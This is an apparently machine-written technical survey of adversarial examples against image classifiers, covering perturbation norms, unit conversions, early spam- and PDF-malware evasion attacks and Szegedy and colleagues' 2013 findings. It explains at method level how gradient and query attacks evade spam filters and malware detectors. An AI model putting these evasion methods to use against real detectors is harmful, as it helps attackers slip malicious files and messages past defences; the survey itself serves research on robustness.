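# Robustness of deep image classifiers to L2-bounded adversarial perturbations: attacks and defences from 2014 to 2019

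## What an L2 perturbation budget is

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, give it a wrong label. The change is often too faint for a person to see. In an early demonstration, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs of various objects so that a well-known network labelled them all as ostriches (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013).

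Researchers who build classifiers to withstand adversarial perturbations and researchers who try to break them both need to measure how large a perturbation is. Much of the work up to 2019 used the L2 norm, or Euclidean length. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest length an attacker may use. "70% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5" means that the classifier still labelled 70% of the test images correctly when an attacker could move each one by a distance of up to 0.5. Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on the size of the image and the scale of its pixel values, and the 70% depends on how good the attacker was.

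### Images, classifiers and gradients

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Writing out an h × w grid in a single row gives a vector of hw numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its vector has 3hw numbers. Most papers scale every value to between 0 and 1.

Nearly all the measurements use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, so each image has 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship. Each is 32 × 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. Many networks take them at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and some at 299 × 299, or 268,203 values. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per value, and a perturbation is the vector from one point to another.

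A neural network passes the vector through a series of layers and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which are positive and add up to 1. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the classifier returns that class as its label. All the points that receive the same label make up a region of the space. Where the two highest logits tie, one region meets another, and this surface is the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies a short way across the boundary from an ordinary image.

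Training leaves the images unchanged and adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Back-propagation works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to compute how the loss changes with each weight. Carrying the calculation one step further, to the pixels, gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises.

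For a two-class linear classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. The classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and uses only the sign to choose a class, so the boundary is flat and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from this case, in which the smallest perturbation is −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂² and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For example, if an image has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, then f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖₂ = 5. The boundary is therefore 0.6 away, and the perturbation (−0.36, −0.48) reaches it. Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no such formula gives the distance to them.

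### Four norms

For a perturbation r with entries r₁ to rₙ, the family of Lp norms is

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the Lp norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the vector's ordinary length. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single value. The L0 "norm" counts how many entries changed, regardless of by how much. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L1 norm of 0.7, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4.

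A budget in any of these norms defines a set of permitted images around the original, called a ball whatever its shape. The L2 ball is round and the L∞ ball is a cube. They differ more in thousands of dimensions than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps from black to full brightness. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount produces a perturbation of L2 length 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That is more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so the corners of the cube lie far outside the L2 ball. But an L2 attacker can put the entire 0.5 into one value, a change about sixteen times larger than the L∞ budget permits, so neither ball contains the other.

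A classifier that is robust in one norm may therefore not be robust in another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers over a range of budgets in all four norms. The classifier that ranked first under L∞, the norm it was trained for, ranked sixteenth under L2.

L2 is convenient because Euclidean geometry supplies perpendiculars and projections, as in the linear example. The squared length is also smooth, so an attacker can include it directly in an optimization objective and follow its gradient. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found L0 and L∞ harder to optimize. L0 is not differentiable, so their L0 attack runs their L2 attack at every step. L∞ penalises only the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent shrinks the first while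 the second grows past it, and then does the reverse.

L2 length also stays the same under any rotation of the space, so no direction is special. Later proofs of robustness use the fact that Gaussian noise with equal variance in every pixel has the same symmetry. These properties do not make L2 a good model of human vision, and Carlini and Wagner write that no norm is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity.

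### Minimum distance and accuracy at a budget

Papers on L2 robustness ask one of two questions. Some ask how far a given image is from the nearest wrong label. For an image x that the network labels correctly, this minimum distance is

d(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that the label of x + r is wrong and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

The constraint on the pixel values keeps the result a displayable image. Szegedy and colleagues posed nearly this problem, with a chosen wrong label. Papers that take this approach usually report the average or median distance over many images.

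Other papers fix ε in advance and measure how often the attacker succeeds. The attacker searches the ball of radius ε around each image for the point with the highest loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average of these highest losses over the test images is the share the attacker can get misclassified. That loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, so in practice attackers try to maximise cross-entropy or a similar loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried.

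A curve joins the two. Give each image that the network already gets wrong a minimum distance of zero. Then the accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose minimum distance exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images).

Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1. The curve of accuracy against ε drops below 50% at 0.4, the median distance, and the area under it is 0.48, the mean distance. A reported median distance and a reported robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 are therefore different points on the same curve.

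An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation produces the full curve from a single run, since the distances only need to be sorted. For an attack with a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a binary search on ε for each image to find the smallest budget that works.

Many papers have nevertheless reported results for only one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 publications from three recent machine-learning conferences did so. The choice of budget is largely habit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) looked for a rigorous justification of the common values and found none. The standard L2 budgets are now 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet.

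This matters because the curves of different classifiers cross. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ perturbations with one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the L∞ classifier scored 71.1% and the other 58.9%, but at larger budgets the order reversed. Over the range of L2 budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking.

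### What the attacker wants and knows

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask everyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The norm and the budget describe the capabilities. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not stay within an L2 ball, but they defend testing within the ball because a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

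An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. The untargeted minimum distance is the smallest of the targeted ones, and other targets can require much larger perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 length of 0.17 for the easiest wrong class for each image, 0.33 for a class drawn at random and 0.51 for the hardest. Published distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule for choosing the target.

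A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the defence, and can compute input gradients. Black-box attacks do not use the weights, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts them by what they use instead. Score-based attacks use the logits or probabilities. Transfer-based attacks train a substitute network, attack it, and rely on the resulting adversarial example to fool the original network too. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

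Evaluations of defences normally assume a white-box attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within that budget, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. However, a classifier that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

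### Upper and lower bounds

For a deep network, the minimum L2 distance from an input to an adversarial example is usually intractable to compute exactly, so the published figures are bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a robustness certificate gives a lower bound.

If an attack finds an adversarial example using a perturbation of length 0.8, the minimum distance for that image is at most 0.8. It may be far less, since a better attack might have succeeded at 0.1. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the attack may have been weak. A certificate gives a lower bound on the minimum distance by guaranteeing, either with certainty or with a stated high probability, that no perturbation up to some length changes the label. A certificate for 0.3 means the minimum distance is at least 0.3, but a crude method of proof may give a bound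 far below the true value.

Accuracies are bounded in the same way. At any budget, the certified accuracy is at most the true share of images that no attacker can break, and the robust accuracy measured with attacks is at least that share. If a certificate holds only with high probability, so does its bound. An attack that misses successful perturbations therefore overstates a defence's robustness, a mistake that recurs throughout the history of the subject.

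Measured robust accuracies still fall as attacks improve. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) ranks classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier for which AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% at an L2 budget of 3.0. Their own combination of attacks lowered this upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy to 15.5%. For most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the two measurements differed by less than one percentage point at a budget of 0.5, so those figures look close to settled.

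The distance between images of different classes limits the budget at which a classifier can be robust. Carlini and colleagues point out that for a typical MNIST digit, the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9 away in L2 distance. An attacker with a budget of 9 could usually replace one with the other, and a classifier robust at that budget would have to give both the same label, so it would be wrong about one of them.

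### Converting the units

Carlini and Wagner report the total L2 length of a perturbation with pixel values between 0 and 1, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1. Later work largely follows this convention. For example, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies it to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. Other papers, especially early ones, use different units, so their figures need to be converted before they can be compared.

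The simplest difference between L2 budgets in different papers is the pixel scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets a budget of 2,000 for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 7.84.

Szegedy and colleagues report a root-mean-square change, √(Σrᵢ²/n), which describes the typical change to one value. Multiplying it by √n gives the perturbation's L2 length. Several of their MNIST networks have average distortions near 0.06, which corresponds to an L2 length of about 0.06 × √784 = 1.68. For colour images, the conversion depends on whether n counts pixels or colour values, which changes the result by a factor of √3.

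Brendel and colleagues leave out the square root and report the median of ‖r‖₂²/n, so converting their scores to L2 lengths requires multiplying by n and taking the root. They tested Carlini and Wagner's networks with the pair's own attack and obtained scores of 0.0022 for MNIST and 0.0000075 for CIFAR-10, which convert to lengths of 1.31 and 0.15. Carlini and Wagner had reported mean lengths of 1.36 and 0.17 for the easiest wrong class. The agreement is about as close as one could expect between medians and means.

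*DeepFool* divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the image. This is the least convenient unit, because converting it requires the length of a typical image. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, give average image lengths of 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet on the 0–255 scale, or about 28.9 and 197 on the 0–1 scale. The relative distance of 0.023 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for one CIFAR-10 network is therefore roughly 0.67 on the 0–1 scale. This is only an estimate, because it multiplies an average ratio by an average length instead of converting each image separately. The error would be larger if the original measurements used images from which the average brightness had been subtracted.

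| Unit in the paper | Conversion to total L2 length, pixels in [0,1] | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total length, pixels 0–255 | divide by 255 | 2,000 → 7.84 |
| Root-mean-square change per value | multiply by √n | 0.06 on MNIST → 1.68 |
| Mean squared change per value | multiply by n, take the square root | 0.0022 on MNIST → 1.31 |
| Length relative to the image | multiply by the image's length | 0.023 on CIFAR-10 → about 0.67 |

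Total length has its own drawback because it grows with the size of the image. The standard ImageNet budget of 3.0 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but it is slightly stricter per value. Spread evenly over all the values, 0.5 changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, and 3.0 changes each value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by about 2.0.

A perturbation can be too small for an image file to record. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 0.17, spread evenly, changes each value by less than one brightness step, and rounding to whole steps could erase it. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their images before counting an attack as a success, and when rounding made an attack fail, they searched nearby whole-step images for one that worked.

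## Evasion attacks on shallow classifiers, up to 2013

Spam first led researchers to study inputs altered to fool a classifier. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation, and filters that had worked well stopped catching these emails. Malware detectors face the same problem. Security researchers call it evasion when an attacker changes a malicious item so that an already trained classifier lets it through, without altering the training data. The classifiers of this period were shallow, with at most one hidden layer between the input and the score.

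### The cheapest disguise for a spam message

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email. It is a linear classifier because it adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to the message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold. This is a minimum-distance problem with a penalty per word in place of a norm.

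If all words are equally hard to add, the spammer starts with those the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues tested this attack on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In one configuration, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which took into account what the spammer would do, missed only 93, but the spammer in that test was still attacking the first filter. When the two sides took turns, with the spammer fitting a new model to the filter's latest decisions, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels as the same words went in and out of use.

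Dalvi's spammer knows every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered one who can only send messages to a test account and see which get through, as in a decision-based attack. They measured the cost of a disguised message x by

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. When every price is 1, this is the L1 distance.

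A linear classifier with continuous features is easy to attack under this cost, because the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost per unit of change. For the earlier two-pixel classifier with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 3, the smallest L1 change lowers the second pixel by 0.75 and leaves the first alone, whereas the smallest L2 change alters both. Lowd and Meek's attacker estimates the weights by varying one feature at a time. They proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, they guaranteed a cost within a factor of two of the minimum, provided every change has the same cost.

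They then attacked two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Disguising a message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes and 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words available. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

Curved boundaries make the choice of norm matter more. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studied classifiers for which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the malicious class is convex, and the attacker tests two points on each of the D axes, at distance 1 on either side of the original. If all these points are malicious, so is everything between them, which is the L1 ball of radius 1. The largest L2 ball inside it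 has radius 1/√D, or 1/28 for an MNIST image.

Nelson and colleagues proved that any attack that uses only the classifier's labels needs, in the worst case, at least α^((D−2)/2) queries to come within a factor c of the minimum L2 distance, where D is the number of input dimensions and α = c²/(c² − 1). For 784 pixels and a factor of two, that is about 10⁴⁹ queries. If the legitimate class is convex, a polynomial number of queries is enough, even for L2.

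### Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack

By 2013, more researchers were coming to think that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and had succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the failure to the attack, which was suited to linear classifiers. A better attack could follow the gradient of the classifier's score, however curved the decision boundary is.

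Biggio, Corona, Nelson, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues used this idea to build a general attack, which they presented in Prague in September 2013 in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. The target classifier computes a score g(x), called the discriminant function, and labels x malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The group specified the attacker in three respects.

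- **Goal.** The attacker wants the lowest possible score for a malicious sample. A sample that barely crosses the boundary would also count as an error, but the defender could catch it again by adjusting the threshold slightly.
- **Knowledge.** An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier. One with limited knowledge knows only which features it uses and what type of classifier it is. This second attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target where possible, trains a surrogate classifier and attacks that instead.
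- **Capability.** The attacker can change test samples but not the training data, and can move each sample by at most a distance d_max. The application may add further limits, such as features that can only increase.

The attack therefore solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where x₀ is the original sample and d is whatever distance suits the application. With limited knowledge, the surrogate's score takes the place of g. Lowd and Meek had asked for the smallest change that works, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget and asked how much damage an attacker could do within it. They solved the problem by projected gradient descent:

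1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current point and scale it to unit length.
2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x₀, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the objective stops falling appreciably.

The method works on any classifier whose score has a computable gradient. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point. Biggio and colleagues also derived the gradient for support vector machines (SVMs) and for a neural network with one hidden layer. An SVM places the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. The boundary can be linear, or the SVM can use a kernel, a measure of similarity to the training samples, to draw a curved one.

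Gradient descent on g has a weakness, which is that training constrains g only where there are training samples. Elsewhere the score can take almost any value, and the descent may stop in an empty region where g is flat and still positive. A surrogate is also least reliable in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

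The sum runs over n known legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and decreases with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x, so subtracting it moves the attack towards them. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal. Setting λ to zero removes it. A larger λ makes the descent less direct, so the attack may need more changes, but it is less likely to get stuck.

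### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on MNIST, in what they called a toy example. They trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen images of two digits, scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, and gave the attacker perfect knowledge. The attack started from a correctly classified 3 and tried to make the SVM label it a 7. Each iteration changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, so 500 iterations used the whole budget of 5,000.

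When the attack omitted the mimicry term, the SVM reliably mislabelled the image, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The experiment tested the attack on one image and gives no success rate over a test set.

The budget of 5000/255, or 19.6, is an L1 norm, which determines the L2 length only to within a range. If the attack spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel changes by 0.025 and the L2 length is 19.6/√784, or about 0.7. The L2 length is greatest when the attack changes as few pixels as possible. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, that takes 20 pixels, 19 changed by 1 and one by 0.61, and the length is √(19 + 0.61²), or about 4.4. Later papers measured average L2 distances of 1.36 and 1.68 for neural networks on MNIST, both within this range, so the budget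 is little help in judging whether the SVM was more or less robust than those networks. The label had also changed before the attack used the full budget.

### Malicious PDF files and flat gradients

The main experiment tested detectors of malicious PDF files, which can carry code in embedded objects. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only increase the counts. The L1 distance is then the number of keywords added, and they varied the maximum allowed from 0 to 50. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, split five times into halves for training and testing. For each maximum, they measured the share of malicious files that evaded detection when the detector wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate ones.

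Linear SVMs almost always failed after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly training had penalised large weights. A linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum of 100, and then moved on to the next. SVMs with a curved boundary were somewhat harder to evade. Attackers with limited knowledge, who used surrogates trained on only 100 files, were almost as successful.

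The neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the attack stopped after a few steps. The formula for the gradient shows where the flatness comes from. The network's output is g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h here stands for the weighted sum of the hidden neurons plus a constant, and

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ,

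where δₖ is the output of hidden neuron k, vₖᵢ is its weight on input i and wₖ is its weight in the sum. If the network is confident that a file is malicious, with g = 0.999, the factor g(1 − g) is about 0.001. Hidden neurons close to 0 or 1 shrink the gradient further. Rescaling it to unit length restores the size of the step, but the score still barely falls, which is the attack's signal to stop.

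With the mimicry term switched on (λ = 500), many more malicious files evaded the networks, because the term's own gradient pointed towards legitimate files even where g was flat. The nonlinear SVMs also became easier to evade. The linear SVMs became harder to evade, because following the gradient of g alone had already worked and the mimicry term wasted keywords on a less direct path.

This is an early case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Nobody had designed the networks to have flat gradients. A researcher who had run only the plain attack would have concluded that neural networks were the safest choice. Several defences proposed up to 2018 appeared to work for the same reason.

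### Who discovered adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues' paper on deep networks appeared later in 2013, and many later papers treat it as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli dispute this. They trace the field to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005 and describe the two discoveries of 2013 as parallel, made from different starting points. Both co-wrote the Prague paper, so they have a stake in the question, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives a similar account. It credits both groups with independently discovering gradient-based attacks, and Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples".

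The Prague paper contained several elements that later work on deep networks used or rediscovered: an iterative gradient attack with projection, an explicit distance budget, curves of the error rate as the budget grows, and a demonstration that attacks computed on a surrogate work against the original classifier. Biggio and Roli write that it also contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. In the paper, however, the target of the MNIST attack is a linear SVM, and the nonlinear targets are all PDF detectors.

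"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (Biggio et al., 2013) did not test deep networks, since its largest models had a single hidden layer, and it measured no L2 distances on images. It also did not find that the changes could be imperceptible. That finding surprised Szegedy and colleagues, who had been trying to interpret what networks learn and expected to see obvious alterations. Biggio's group had no reason to look for the smallest change, because a malicious PDF only has to keep working.

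Biggio and Roli consider it a mistake to search for minimal perturbations when testing security. They argue that minimal perturbations support conclusions only about an average distance, while a maximum-confidence attack at each budget gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. That is a fair criticism of papers that report only an average, but each image's minimum distance can be used to plot the same curve. Their argument is stronger for attacks that use a surrogate, because an example that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

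*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) later reported L2 measurements on similar shallow classifiers. It tested linear and nonlinear SVMs, other linear classifiers and small neural networks on MNIST 8s and 9s, with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. It also offers a reason why the image changes that fool simple classifiers are easier to see. To a first approximation, an L2 budget of ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the length of the input gradient. Simple classifiers with few inputs tend to have short gradients, so an attacker needs a larger change. Within each type of classifier tested, the version with the stronger penalty on complexity had shorter gradients and withstood the attack better. This comparison does not hold between types, so a linear SVM with longer gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool.

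## The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013 to 2014

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. Part of the paper is about what individual hidden neurons respond to, and the rest is about adversarial examples. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

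Deep networks had recently begun to win image-recognition competitions. One explanation was that their many layers let them generalise to images far from anything in the training set. For example, a network can recognise a car photographed from a new angle, even though the image may differ from every training photograph in most of its pixels. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that this explanation rests on the assumption that the network also works very close to its training images. If it labels a photograph correctly, it should give the same label to any copy with changes too small to see. Many older methods, including SVMs with common kernels, rely on this kind of smoothness, but the main result of Szegedy and colleagues' paper is that deep networks lack it.

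### Searching for the nearest wrong label

For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, the minimum-distance problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ.

The first constraint makes the problem hard because a label has no useful gradient. The region of images with label l can also have a complicated shape, so a local search may stop at an image that is not the nearest one to the original. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) shows that if the attacker accepts any wrong label, the problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier, because the images that keep the right label form a convex region and the attacker has to search outside it.

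Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ.

The loss has a gradient and is low when the network assigns a high probability to l. The constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. For each value of c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients and keeps every variable between fixed limits. Such methods require too much computation to train a network with millions of weights, but here the only variables are the pixels.

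The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, shows what c does. After the image has moved a distance t straight towards the boundary, f has fallen to 3 − 5t, and the cross-entropy for the other class is log(1 + e^(3−5t)). With c = 1, the sum of the two terms is smallest at t = 0.88, which is well past the boundary at 0.6. With c = 2.4, it is smallest at 0.616. Once c exceeds 2.5, distance costs too much and the image stays on its own side. The best c is therefore the largest one that still changes the label. (Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.)

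Tabacof and Valle put the constant on the loss and describe in full how they search for it. They start with a tiny value and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked, starting each run from the last successful perturbation. The penalty method gives the exact minimum when the loss is convex, but a deep network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

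### Distances on MNIST

The MNIST experiments covered three linear classifiers, two networks that each had two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, and one classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The linear classifiers differed in their weight decay λ, a penalty on large weights during training. Szegedy and colleagues attacked the training images and reported the average distortion at which accuracy on those images reached zero.

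| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion (root-mean-square) | Total L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 hidden neurons | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 hidden neurons | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 neurons | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

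Both sigmoid networks labelled every training image correctly, but the attack could still change the label by moving a very short distance from those images. The networks made less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear classifier, but the perturbations needed to change their labels were about the same length, so their higher accuracy had not made them more robust.

The strongest weight decay more than doubled the distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but the classifier then got one test digit in five wrong. Weight decay must have changed the pattern of the weights and not just their size, for example by spreading them over more pixels. The distance to a linear boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, so shrinking all the weights and the constant term by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

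Random noise did far less harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a typical length of 8.4, more than four times that of the adversarial perturbations, yet the sigmoid networks misclassified no more than 5% of the digits. With a standard deviation of 1, or a length of 28 before any clipping to the permitted range, the digits were hardly readable and accuracy was still 51%. Random noise does less harm because it spreads its length over all 784 dimensions, so noise of length 28 moves the image by only about 28/√784 = 1 along any particular direction. An adversarial perturbation puts its whole length of 1.6 or 1.8 into a direction that changes the network's classification.

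### Photographs

The ImageNet experiment targeted AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and produced the ostrich pictures mentioned at the start. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065. This corresponds to an L2 length of about 2.5 if distortion is averaged over an image's colour values, or about 1.5 if it is averaged over pixels. Even the larger figure is below today's standard ImageNet budget of 3.0. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change each colour value by less than two of the 255 brightness steps, which explains why nobody could see the difference.

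Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with a billion parameters that had learned from ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on top of it, and small perturbations made the detector miss cars it had recognised.

### Adversarial examples that fool other networks

To test whether adversarial perturbations depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, Szegedy and colleagues gave the images made for each MNIST classifier to all the others. Images made for the larger sigmoid network caused error rates of 20.3% on the smaller one and 38.2% on the linear classifier with the weakest penalty. Images made for the smaller sigmoid network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger one. The autoencoder was the hardest to fool with images made for the two sigmoid networks, with error rates of 2% and 2.7%. Perturbations made for the heavily penalised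 linear classifier transferred best, fooling the smaller sigmoid network 48.1% of the time, but they were also more than twice as large as most of the others.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same architecture, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456. This time the attack used test images. The group then enlarged each perturbation to a root-mean-square size of 0.1 and repeated the comparison.

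| Perturbation | L2 length | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 1.7 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 1.7 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 1.6 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 1.7 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 2.8 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 2.8 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 2.8 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
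| Random noise | 2.8 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits, so the shortest perturbations had only a small effect, raising its error to 5.9%. The longer ones raised it to 43%, while random noise of the same length had almost no effect. A and C shared no training images, so overfitting to particular images cannot explain the result.

Enlarging a perturbation helps it transfer because the second network's decision boundary may lie slightly farther away than the first's. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this gap on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Moving along the gradient of the loss, they reached one network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. Based on those figures, a perturbation of 2.8 should nearly always have transferred.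 It probably transferred less often in 2013 because L-BFGS fits the direction closely to one network, whereas a single gradient captures more of what networks share.

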